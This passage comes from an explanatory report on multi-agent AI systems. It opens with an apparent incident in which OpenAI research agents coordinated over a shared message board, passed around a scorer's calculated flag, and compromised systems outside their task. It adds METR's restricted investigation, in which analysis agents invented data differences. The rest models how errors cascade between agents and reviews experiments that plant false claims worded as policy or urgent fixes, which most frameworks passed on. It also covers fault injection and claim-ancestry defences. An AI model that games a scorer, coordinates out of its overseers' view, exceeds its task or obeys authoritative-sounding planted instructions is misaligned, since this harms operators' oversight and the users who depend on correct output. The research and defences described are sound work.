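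Self-sacrifice is harder to explain, because reinforcement learning normally favours behaviour that earns the agent a reward. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests that OpenAI trained agents together in a way that rewarded the group. Training could then have reinforced an agent's choice to give up its own reward. OpenAI confirms that it trained the model to collaborate, but not that it used group rewards in this way.

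Many of the cases have a simpler explanation. Agents that had already seen the calculated flag expected the scorer to fail them, so they thought they had little to lose. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its chances might already be near zero. But this doesn't explain why so many agents shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks.

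Learned coordination is a tendency in each copy of a model, so one agent alone with an empty package store might still look for messages or leave a note. Emergent coordination exists only while several agents affect one another, as when work passed from PHASEONE10841 to its successor and then to hundreds of others. By this distinction, the agents' tendency to look for one another was probably learned, at least in part, while the division of work on the July board was emergent.

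The learned part also seems to have begun with interaction. Agents came across one another's notes during training, and reinforcement turned this chance discovery into a habit. In July, thousands of agents built on the resulting model ran side by side.

Conventions could also spread without further training. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted message signing from what the earlier agents had left there.

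### Separating training from contact

Running the agents separately and then together would show what contact between them added, but wouldn't distinguish it from the effects of training. Distinguishing the two would take four sets of runs with otherwise similar models.

| | Agents can't communicate | Agents can use a board |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without a board | Shows how agents behave with neither | Shows the effect of contact |
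| Model trained while a board existed | Shows the effect of training | Closest to the July incident |

Neither OpenAI nor METR reports such a comparison. The events in May are a rough substitute for the top right-hand case, because the first agents to leave notes had no established board to learn from. Other agents began finding notes within a day, whereas 53 agents posted on the July board within three hours. One would expect this faster growth if the model had learned to look for messages. But the tasks also differed, and OpenAI gave some July agents budgets large enough to run for days, so the difference can't be attributed to training alone.

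Outsiders can't easily run the missing tests. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so METR had access only to records of its behaviour. OpenAI has since tested how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products could reduce this rate more than a hundredfold. That suggests the July behaviour would be much rarer in a product, but it doesn't show how much of the coordination came from training.

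### How far to trust the accounts

METR worked from about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, which covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Nobody could read them all in six days, so METR delegated much of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets.

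The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR warns that the analysis agents' summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the activity was. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the descriptions of teamwork, but the 10% estimate for PHASEONE[big] still depends on automated judgements about which messages were assignments.

OpenAI also limited what METR could investigate and publish. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and was limited to seven agreed questions. These excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

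METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms.

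These limits matter most for judging what the model had learned. OpenAI's review of its own training runs is the main evidence that the agents learned to coordinate before July, and METR could not check it.

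## What a cascading failure is and how to calculate its spread

The connections that let agents coordinate also let them pass on mistakes. In a cascading failure, a fault in one part causes faults in others, and the harm grows beyond the original error. Such a failure has four elements, all of which appear in the pump company's mistaken forecast of 12,000 pumps instead of 1,200.

1. The seed error is the first fault, here the extra zero.
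2. A connection carries the fault to another part. The planning agent reads the forecast from a shared file.
3. Propagation happens when the next part adopts the fault. The planning agent asks for 11,800 motors, and the ordering agent prepares the order.
4. The harm exceeds that of the seed error alone. A wrong number in a file that nobody used would cost nothing, but this one could make the company spend $432,000 too much.

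A connection between two agents is not enough for an error to spread. If the planning agent compared the forecast with last month's sales and rejected it, the error would stop there.

### Failures that resemble cascades

Suppose all three agents run on the same model, which reads "03/04" as 3 April when the supplier means 4 March. Each agent will get dates wrong without being misled by the others, which makes this a common-cause failure. Reid and colleagues call such a failure "monoculture collapse" when the cause is that the agents run on similar models, and they list it separately from cascading reliability failures.

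An engineer can often tell a cascade from a common-cause failure by correcting the first wrong output and rerunning everything after it. The later errors disappear if they were part of a cascade and remain if they had a common cause. One incident can contain both, as with the OpenAI agents' false belief that the scorer would check their methods. Any agents that drew this conclusion from the published research paper had a common cause for their error, while the belief spread to any that took it from the message board.

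A single agent can also make unrelated errors over a long task. If it copies a price wrongly at step 12 and skips a row at step 40, the final report contains two errors, but the first did not cause the second. Sometimes an early error causes later ones because the agent keeps working from its own earlier text. That resembles a cascade, but no other part of the system has failed.

A large failure isn't necessarily a cascade either. If the forecasting agent deletes ten years of sales records with one mistaken command, the loss is large but the failure hasn't spread. It would become a cascade if the planning agent then took the empty table to mean zero demand and stopped buying motors.

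### OWASP's definition

OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published its 2026 top ten for AI agents in December 2025, with cascading failures as entry ASI08. *Agentic Security*, by the list's chair, Sotiropoulos (2026), shows OWASP's summary of the entries on a slide still labelled "Release Candidate". The summary defines a cascading failure as one in which "a single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents" and their chained actions amplify the harm. This definition contains the same four elements but mentions only agents, although a fault can also pass through a tool, a shared login or a person.

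The words "fault or malicious event" mean a seed error may be accidental or planted. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. The agent may have made the alert up, or an attacker may have inserted it. Either way, other agents accept the alert and start shutting down systems, so the company causes its own outage. But an attacker can choose where to plant an error and how to word it, so spread rates measured on accidental errors may be too low for planted ones.

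ASI08 covers how a fault spreads, wherever it came from. According to *Cascading Failures*, a lesson by the software security company Snyk, a problem confined to one compromised agent or input usually belongs under another entry. Sotiropoulos, for example, classifies a Replit coding agent's deletion of a production database under "rogue agents". In SC Media's summary of ASI08, the symptoms of a cascade include rapid propagation, spread between customers of a shared service, and feedback.

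*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents its ten entries as responses to real incidents. It names an incident for six of them, but not for cascading failures, so the list is better evidence of what security specialists worry about than of how often cascades happen.

### Reliability along a chain

The simplest calculation assumes that a task succeeds only if every step does. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰) and a 100-step task about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

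| Reliability per step | All 50 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

Steps are independent if the success or failure of one doesn't change the probability that the others succeed. This is often unrealistic, because a confusing task can make many steps fail together. At one extreme, all the steps fail in the same 1% of runs, so the whole task succeeds 99% of the time, however long it is. At the other extreme, each of 50 steps fails in a different 1% of runs, so only half the runs succeed. A 50-step task whose steps are each 99% reliable can therefore succeed anywhere from 50% to 99% of the time.

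The formula also doesn't account for agents repairing their failures. If an agent reruns a test and repairs nine failures in ten, its effective reliability rises from 99% to 99.9% per step, and its chance of completing 50 steps successfully rises from 61% to 95%.

This calculation gives the chance that something goes wrong somewhere. It doesn't show how many other agents an error will reach.

### Errors that branch

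In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people one infected person infects. For errors, it is the average number of further wrong outputs that one wrong output causes.

Suppose each wrong output reaches three agents, and each agent adopts the error half the time. The reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. One seed error causes 1.5 further errors on average, those cause 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 more, and so on. If a check at every handoff catches 40% of the errors, 60% get past, and the reproduction number falls to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

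| Generation | New errors, no check | New errors, with check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 7.59 | 0.59 |
| Total after the seed | 19.8 | 3.7 |

The check misses more than half of the errors that reach it, but it cuts the total by about four-fifths because it acts in every generation. After ten generations, the total would be 170 without the check and 5.9 with it. When the reproduction number R is below 1, the average total cannot exceed R/(1 − R), which is 9 here. When R is above 1, the total keeps growing until there are no more agents for the error to reach.

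A check must catch more than a third of errors to bring the number from 1.5 to below 1. Sending each output to one agent instead of three would bring it from 1.5 to 0.5, but the other two agents would miss any useful information in that output.

These are averages, and single cases vary widely. Even without a check, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of the first three agents adopts the error. If every adoption is independent, about 24% of seed errors eventually die out on their own. A team could therefore see several errors die out and wrongly conclude that its system is safe.

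An average catch rate can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the check always catches certain kinds of error, which make up 40% of seeds, and never catches the rest. Its average is still 40%, but the errors it misses spread as if there were no check. The expected total after five generations is then 0.6 × 19.8 ≈ 11.9, not 3.7. This can happen when the checker runs on the same model as the agents and misses the same kinds of error they do.

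### From a tree to a network

The branching calculation assumes that errors spread as a tree, with every wrong output reaching agents that have not yet received the error. In a system of ten agents, this soon stops being true, because two agents may pass the error to the same third agent. If each message alone has a 50% chance of being adopted, independently of the other, the third agent has a 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% chance of adopting the error. Counting each message as a separate new error would overstate how many agents are affected, and ignoring the second message would understate the chance that the third agent is affected.

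When agents are connected in a loop, an error can return to the agent that made it, which may then treat it as confirmation from another agent. An agent that corrected the error can also pick it up again.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a cascading failure as a false claim spreading through a dependency graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from one agent to another if the second receives the first one's output. They follow the claim through the graph in rounds. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts it or depends on it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it doesn't count.

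| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of agents |
| aᵢⱼ | 1 if agent i receives agent j's output, otherwise 0 |
| A | The n × n grid containing every aᵢⱼ |
| sᵢ(t) | The probability that agent i has adopted the error at round t |
| S(t) | The average of sᵢ(t) over all agents |
| β (beta) | The probability that one wrong output makes an agent that reads it adopt the error |
| δ (delta) | The probability that an agent with the error drops it in a given round |
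| ρ(A) (rho) | The spectral radius of A, which measures how fast routes through the network multiply |

The model updates each agent's probability as follows:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

The first term is the chance that the agent already had the error and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't have the error but adopts it now. The symbol ∏ⱼ means multiplying the brackets for all agents j. The product is the chance that none of the incoming messages makes agent i adopt the error, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. The formula handles repeated messages by assuming that they act independently, which may not hold when two messages copy the same mistake.

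Early in a cascade few agents have the error, so multiple exposures are rare and the equation becomes simpler. Each round then multiplies the spread by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A). The error grows if this factor is greater than 1, which gives the early risk criterion:

βρ(A) > δ

ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among the grid's eigenvalues. When every output has the same number of readers, ρ(A) equals that number, so it is 3 for four agents that all read one another's outputs and 1 for two agents that read only each other. Hubs raise the value. If nine agents each exchange messages only with one orchestrator, an output has 1.8 readers on average, but ρ(A) is again 3 because every route keeps returning to the orchestrator.

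Xie and colleagues also express the criterion as a ratio, R ≈ βρ(A)/δ. An agent keeps an error for 1/δ rounds on average, so R is roughly the number of readers, times the chance that each adopts the error in a round, times the number of rounds they are exposed to it. With three readers, β = 0.5 and an error that lasts one round (δ = 1), R is 1.5, the same as for the tree.

The criterion separates systems poorly when agents rarely drop an error. Xie and colleagues fitted the equation above to four kinds of network and got values of δ from 0 to 0.025. The ratio is undefined when δ is zero, so they recommend using the inequality instead, but almost any loop satisfies the inequality when δ is that small. An engineer also can't calculate the risk from a diagram of the system alone, because estimating β and δ requires watching some errors spread.

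### The purchasing system as a network

If the pump company's three agents only pass work forward, every route ends at the ordering agent and ρ(A) = 0, as it does for any chain or tree without loops. The criterion would therefore never detect the extra zero, even though the error can pass through all three agents.

For one-way handoffs, it is better to multiply the probabilities along the route. If the planning agent uses 90% of the wrong forecasts it receives, and the ordering agent accepts 90% of the resulting forms, then 81% of wrong forecasts (0.9 × 0.9) lead to a wrong order request.

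The stock table adds a loop, because the ordering agent writes to it and the planning agent reads it the following Monday. Suppose the planning agent has a false note that motors take twelve weeks to arrive, when they take two. It puts the twelve-week figure on the order form, the ordering agent copies it into the stock table, and the planning agent later reads it as a record of actual deliveries.

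The loop between these two agents makes ρ(A) = 1. With one round a week, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the criterion is met because 0.5 × 1 > 0.2, and R ≈ 2.5. An agent working alone would drop the note after five weeks on average. With the loop, it takes almost 15 weeks on average until neither agent has the note, because an agent that has dropped it can get it back from the other.

The 15-week figure comes from working through every combination of the two agents' states. In the equation above, each agent's probability of having the error instead settles at 60%. The equation leaves out the chance that both agents will be free of the error at the same time, after which neither can reintroduce it. Xie and colleagues say their model describes average behaviour, not individual runs, and the difference is large with only two agents.

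### What the models leave out

A single β and a single δ apply equally to every agent, but one agent might check every number while another copies whatever it receives. An agent can also reject an error on first reading, or correct only part of it.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each agent's response to an error separately. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with an injected error, then compare each agent's inputs and outputs across the two runs. Another model scores the differences from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error: false facts, hallucinations (invented content), departures from the source, and irrelevance to the task.

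Yu and colleagues use these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a difference. For example, if one agent halves the difference and the next multiplies it by 1.2, the result is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of the original. They handle loops by counting each call to an agent as a separate step, so a conversation in which two agents each speak three times becomes a sequence of six steps. The model then adds up the effects along every route through the sequence. This method also works for one-way chains, where Xie and colleagues' criterion is always zero.

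Errors can change form as they spread, and a model that tracks a single false claim doesn't capture this. Yu and colleagues account for some of it, because their estimates can link one kind of error in an agent's input to another kind in its output. But their multipliers can't be negative, so the model can't predict that one mistake will cancel another. For example, if the pump forecast and the stock count are both 200 too high, the planning agent will still order the right number of motors.

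An error can even cause the opposite problem, as when an order that is far too large leads to a shortage. Suppose the manager notices the order for 11,800 motors and cancels it by phone, but nobody corrects the stock table. The next Monday, the planning agent counts 11,800 motors as on the way and buys none. The 300 in the storeroom run out in about a week.

The number of errors is also a poor measure of harm. S(t) gives the average share of agents that have adopted a claim, regardless of the harm it could do. Yu and colleagues' scores measure how strongly a system responds to injected errors, not how likely its task is to fail. A misspelt part name could spread to twenty documents and take an hour to fix, while the extra zero could cost $432,000 after passing through only two handoffs. It has an 81% chance of passing through both, so its expected cost is about $350,000 if the manager approves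 whatever reaches her.

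## Experiments on errors passing between agents

Some researchers study how errors pass between agents by collecting runs that went wrong without interference and sorting the failures into types. Others plant an error and measure how far it spreads. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments one false claim reaches every agent, while in others the error score falls as the work moves down the chain.

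### Failures in ordinary runs

Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks (software kits for building agent systems) for *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which first appeared in March 2025. The paper reports failure rates of 41% to 87%, but its models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. Meiklejohn (2026) summarises the results in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*.

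Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 types in three categories. Adding up the shares of the types gives the following totals.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating a step (15.7%) |
| Interaction between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%) |

The most common type of failure in the middle category needs only one agent, so the category is limited evidence about errors that pass between agents. Ignoring another agent's input makes up 1.9% of failures and withholding information 0.85%. No type covers an agent that accepts another agent's false claim. The closest types are missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) and wrong checks. The types also don't record which failure caused which, so researchers can't use them to calculate how many further errors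 one error produces. To calculate that, they need to know where an error began, which is easiest when they introduce the error themselves.

### One planted error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues, whose equation for spread appears above, built teams of three or four agents in six frameworks. They gave one agent in each team a false notice that a data source had moved, and counted the agents whose output repeated or relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent's output did so in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents were affected. Some teams included a reviewer agent, which did not reliably stop the spread.

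How far an error spread depended heavily on which agent had it first. When Xie and colleagues planted a claim in the orchestrator in CrewAI and LangGraph, all the agents adopted it. When they planted it in a worker instead, the adoption rate fell to 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because the claim had to get past the orchestrator to reach any other agent.

These rates are partly due to Xie and colleagues putting the notice in the agent's standing instructions, which an agent is meant to follow. In a second experiment, they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it ended up in the team's final product. They ran each combination of framework, task set and wording 60 times, using tasks in data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge.

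| Wording of the claim | Final products with the claim, five frameworks | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | Near zero, except 46.7% for MetaGPT on mathematics | 0–3% |
| Presented as company policy or as approved | 85–100% | 32–52% |
| Presented as an urgent security fix | 77–100% | 33–47% |

The same frameworks that almost always passed on a planted instruction mostly dropped a bare false statement. The probability that an agent adopts an error (β in the equation) therefore depends heavily on the claim's wording and apparent authority. An engineer who estimates β from clumsily worded errors will underestimate the spread of errors that sound official.

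Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections are harder, but their measure doesn't establish this. It counts the rounds of erroneous work before a correction, which rose from 1.0 for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 for one at step 6. A later correction will nearly always have more of these rounds before it, however easily the agents accept it.

### Chains that hide errors and chains that remove them

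An error can also change as it passes from one agent to the next. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in a chain of four agents that analysed company finances. A wrong revenue figure, for instance, might become a wrong growth rate, then a sentence about strong growth, then an approved conclusion. They measured how often an error escaped detection at each handoff.

| Handoff | What the error turns into | Chance of escaping detection |
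|---|---|---|
| First to second agent | A calculation | 24.6% |
| Second to third agent | Prose | 48.3% |
| Third to fourth agent | An approved conclusion | 89.3% |

Singh and Pawar found that GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. The strongest model they tested, Qwen3.5-397B, detected 87.0% at the first stage. They project from their model of the chain that it would detect only 60–65% at the last stage.

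Multiplying the three escape probabilities gives 10.6%, but 23.7% of the planted errors reached the final output undetected. The later checks may miss the same kinds of error as the first, in which case multiplying the probabilities underestimates how many errors get through.

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report the opposite tendency, that hallucination can decrease as responses pass from agent to agent. They ran 500 chains across ten subjects, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, and scored 1,250 responses. In chains of three agents, the average hallucination score fell by about a third, from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

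The scoring method helps explain how both could fall. Software splits each response into single claims and compares each one with a list of reference facts. A claim that resembles none of them counts as unsupported, even if it is true. A language model also judges the claims, and the final score combines the two assessments. An agent can therefore improve the score without correcting anything, by cutting a specific claim or replacing it with a vaguer one. The small loss of accuracy is consistent with agents sometimes doing this. The score is also not a percentage of false claims, because the comparison formula gives even an exact match a score above zero.

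The later agents in the two chains also had different tasks. In the experiments by Jamshidi and colleagues, every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then answered the same question again, so it could check a claim against the question and what it had learned in training. In the financial chain, each agent turned the material into something else. An agent editing a sentence about strong growth, for example, has little reason to recalculate the growth rate.

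A chain of agents can reduce the total number of errors but increase the number that go undetected. Suppose a chain starts with 100 false claims and removes 36 of them. A checker that detects 72% of false claims at the start would miss 28. If it detects only 51% at the end, it would miss about 31 of the remaining 64.

### What an amplification of 17.2 means

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks, giving single agents and teams equal computing budgets. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task set and agent arrangement.

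| Arrangement | Trace-level error amplification | Extra tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 0% |
| Orchestrator with workers | 4.4 | 285% |
| Orchestrator, with some messages between workers | 5.1 | 515% |
| Peers that debate | 7.8 | 263% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 58% |

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them.

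The 17-fold trace-level amplification that Kim and colleagues report for independent agents measures the extra computational work caused by failures of coordination, which they estimate from the tokens in the traces. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent. The separate task-level figure, the team's error rate divided by the single agent's, is only about 1.1 to 1.3. One agent succeeded in 46.6% of tasks and independent agents in 37.0%, so the error rates were 53.4% and 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18.

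A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates. Suppose n agents work independently on separate parts of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and any error makes the whole task fail. The chance of failure is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. The teams in the experiment had no more than four agents, so they could fail at most four times as often as a single agent.

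The word "amplification" is misleading for independent agents, which exchange no messages and so can't pass errors to each other. The orchestrator's advantage may come from checking the workers' results before combining them. But once Kim and colleagues controlled for the other measures of coordination, such as efficiency, trace-level amplification was no longer significantly related to performance (p = 0.658).

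The type of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, where agents could research news, filings and operations in parallel, teams with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, and even independent agents scored 57% higher. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, teams with an orchestrator scored 50.3% lower than a single agent, and independent agents scored 70.0% lower. To make a stone wall, a single agent could look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

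### Predicting a system from its agents

Measuring how each agent responds to an error might let researchers predict how a whole system will respond without testing every arrangement. Yu and colleagues try this with a method called REPA. It starts from the paired runs described earlier and the scoring model's four ratings of how each agent's input and output changed, then takes four steps.

1. REPA estimates how changes in the original material and in other agents' messages combine to change an agent's input.
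2. It separately estimates how a change in that agent's input changes its output.
3. For a new question, it takes only the measured size of the planted error. It predicts the first agent's output, uses that prediction as input for the next agent, and continues to the end.
4. Yu and colleagues compare the predicted change in the final output with the measured one.

The first step adds a multiplier in front of each agent for the share of the incoming change that its input picks up. If that share is 90% for both agents in the earlier pair, whose own multipliers are 0.5 and 1.2, an error that changes the original material by 0.8 changes the final output by 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.2 ≈ 0.39. With four scores, each multiplier becomes a table with an entry for every pair of error kinds. REPA chooses the tables that best fit the paired runs, with a penalty that discourages extreme values.

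Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. REPA's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses, where 1 means every test condition is in the right order. Direct regression, which predicts the final output from the planted error without considering the agents in between, had a correlation of 0.47. The difference suggests that information about the individual agents and their connections improves the predictions.

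REPA is better at ranking than at predicting sizes. Its average error was 0.23, only slightly lower than the 0.25 of direct regression. Across ten subject areas, its rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and a good ranking did not guarantee accurate size predictions. The researchers also told the scoring model which error they had planted and instructed it not to treat this as evidence, so its ratings were not fully blind.

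The same experiments also measured wrong answers, which REPA doesn't predict. When Yu and colleagues put a false fact into material that several agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When they gave the false fact to only one agent, so that it had to spread from there to the others, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

### Why the results differ

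Much of the apparent conflict is about what the researchers counted.

| Study | Source of the errors | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Planted instruction | Agents that adopt the claim | 89–100% |
| Singh and Pawar | Planted facts | Errors a checker misses | Rises at each handoff |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The agents' own answers | Average score per claim | Falls by about a third |
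| Kim and colleagues | The agents' own work | Error rate relative to one agent | 1.1–1.3 times |
| Yu and colleagues | Planted facts | Loss of accuracy | 2–4 points from one agent, 16–27 from shared material |

Planted and natural errors probably behave differently. A researcher can make a planted claim plausible and place it where agents will use it, whereas natural errors include obvious mistakes that the next agent detects immediately. Natural errors can also come from a weakness of one model. In a chain of three different models, the other models may catch these errors, but a team built on a single model would lose part of that advantage.

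How far an error spreads also depends on the order of the agents, because an orchestrator passes a false claim to everyone, while a worker may pass it to nobody. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that results still depend on order as models get larger, and that larger models correct one another less. The experiments by Yu and colleagues offer some support for caution about larger models. Their largest model was the most accurate before they added errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in the team arrangements when the shared material was false. However, this comparison did not test order, and a model that starts with a higher score has more points to lose.

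The evidence doesn't show that agents generally amplify errors or generally reduce them. Later agents are likely to reduce errors if they still have the original question and sources, but errors are likely to spread if an instruction looks authoritative or later agents can no longer see the original figures.

### Tracing where a claim came from

Xie and colleagues tested a defence that keeps a record of confirmed claims, showing where each one came from and which others it depends on. Software intercepts every message between agents, splits it into single claims and compares each with the record. At the pump company, such a record would connect the order for 11,800 motors to the forecast of 12,000 pumps, so anyone who corrected the forecast could find the order that relied on it.

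The software passes claims that follow from the confirmed record. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence for a rewrite. After a limited number of rewrites, it removes any claims that still contradict the record. The software has three settings for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The lightest forwards them with a warning label, the middle one checks only those from influential agents such as orchestrators, and the strictest checks them all.

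Xie and colleagues compared this with three other defences in three frameworks, with 1,080 runs for each defence.

| Defence | Final product free of the planted claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Control of which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |
| Screening of whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
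| Claim ancestry, lightest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim ancestry, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim ancestry, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Two of the rival defences have decent figures in the first column only because they often stopped the work. The 32% figure comes from agents that reviewed their own messages, which is itself a defence. In a separate test with no defence, only 2.2% of final products were free of the claim.

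That test also shows which parts of the method matter. When Xie and colleagues switched off the splitting into claims, the success rate was 40%, though it varied widely between runs. Without detection, it was 14.4%. Detecting false claims did little good when the method couldn't block messages. That version had a success rate of 3.1%, barely better than nothing, even though it used almost 35,000 tokens.

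Some results were weaker than the averages. In LangGraph, the lightest setting blocked only 58.3% of claims presented as company policy. The checks also relied on a knowledge base the researchers had built themselves, and a company may have no such reference for next month's demand. If a false claim entered the confirmed record, the software would start rejecting true claims that contradicted it.

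### Checks and formats at handoffs

Singh and Pawar found that using the same checking tools at each handoff, instead of only at the end, cut the share of errors that survived from 58.4% to 16.2%. Checking only at the end was 2.3 percentage points better than not checking. They recommend prioritising the handoff between the first and second agents, where a checker can still compare a figure with its source. This makes sense for errors that begin at the first stage, as all of theirs did, but a check there would come too early to catch a calculation mistake by the second agent.

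Helping one chosen agent takes fewer tokens than checking every agent. Yu and colleagues used REPA to pick a single agent and gave it extra evidence from a search of reference documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over a system without that evidence, while token use rose by 16%. Giving the evidence to every agent used far more tokens, and on two of the three models its accuracy differed little from that of helping one agent. The questions contained no planted errors, so the experiment shows a gain in general accuracy but does not show that the method contains cascades.

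The evidence for structured handoffs is more indirect. MetaGPT's agents pass on set documents, such as product requirements, a design and code, instead of chatting freely, but the planted notice still reached all of them. Like the booking form described earlier, these documents can carry a wrong value. The drop to 40% without claim splitting suggests that dividing a message into separate statements helps a checker, though the benefit came from the splitting and the checks together. A direct test of formats would run the same agents once with free text and once with fixed fields, and in both runs omit some values and falsify others.

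### Fault injection

Engineers can also cause faults in a system deliberately to see how it responds, a practice called fault injection that has long been used on ordinary computer networks. In February 2026, Jia, Deng and colleagues adapted it to language-model agents with MAS-FIRE. Meiklejohn reports that MAS-FIRE covers 15 faults, eight within an agent, such as losing memory or choosing the wrong tool, and seven between agents, such as a flood of messages. The software creates these faults by changing an agent's prompt, rewriting its response or sending messages to the wrong place.

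Jia and colleagues tested three frameworks with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Linear chains of agents were very vulnerable, while systems that revisited and revised their work scored 79–91% for robustness. One fault, called blind trust, tells an agent to accept another agent's instructions without question. GPT-5 scored 6.3% with this fault, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones. But the fault is itself an instruction, so GPT-5 may have scored low partly because it obeyed the tester. It might not trust another agent's mistake without being told to.

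An operator can use the same technique on its own system. At the pump company, an engineer could copy the system so that the copy can't place real orders, change the forecast from 1,200 to 12,000 and record which agents pass the error on. She would need to vary the mistake, because an agent that notices an extra zero may miss a forecast that is 15% too high. She would also need many trials, because even if none of 20 planted errors gets through, the true rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

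### From laboratory pipelines to deployed systems

Experiments with planted errors show what happens after an error enters a system, but not how often errors enter it. Suppose one company's agents make a serious error in one job out of 1,000 and it always spreads, while another company's agents make one in every 10 jobs and 5% of these errors spread. The first company has a cascade in 0.1% of jobs and the second in 0.5%, but the first system would look far more dangerous in an experiment with planted errors.

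Laboratory tasks also have known answers, so researchers can tell when an agent is wrong. Reid and colleagues point out that in fields such as law, checking an agent's work requires a qualified practitioner. Errors there may persist longer than in laboratory tests and may go uncounted.

Xie and colleagues tested a handful of agents over a few rounds of messages. In a company, a false entry in shared memory could last for weeks and reach agents that nobody meant to connect. Deployed systems may also have protections that the test pipelines lacked, such as spending limits, ordinary code that rejects impossible values, and a manager who knows the company's usual sales. Any reviewer in the test pipelines was another agent. The rates measured in the experiments could therefore be too high or too low for a particular company, and the question could be settled only from its own records. Those records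 would have to include the errors that agents or people caught, because incident reports cover only the ones that got through.

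## When agents agree on something false

False consensus is agreement among agents on a wrong answer. It does extra harm because people and software often treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right. Once an error has reached every agent, comparing their answers no longer reveals it. In Xie and colleagues' definition, the average share of agents that hold the false claim must rise above a chosen threshold and stay there for a set number of rounds, which excludes mistakes that the agents soon correct.

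Agents can also all be wrong without agreeing. The AI Village is a public experiment in which the organisation AI Digest gives agents computers, internet access and a group chat. At one of its events in June 2026, a guest held a coat hanger up to a camera, and three agents tried to identify it. According to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), a summary written by a language model, one agent called it a utility knife, one a strap or a piece of cloth, and one a blank white rectangle. Because the answers differed, anyone comparing them could tell that at least two were wrong. If all three agents had said "utility knife", comparing their answers would not have revealed the mistake.

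### Shared flaws, deference and drift

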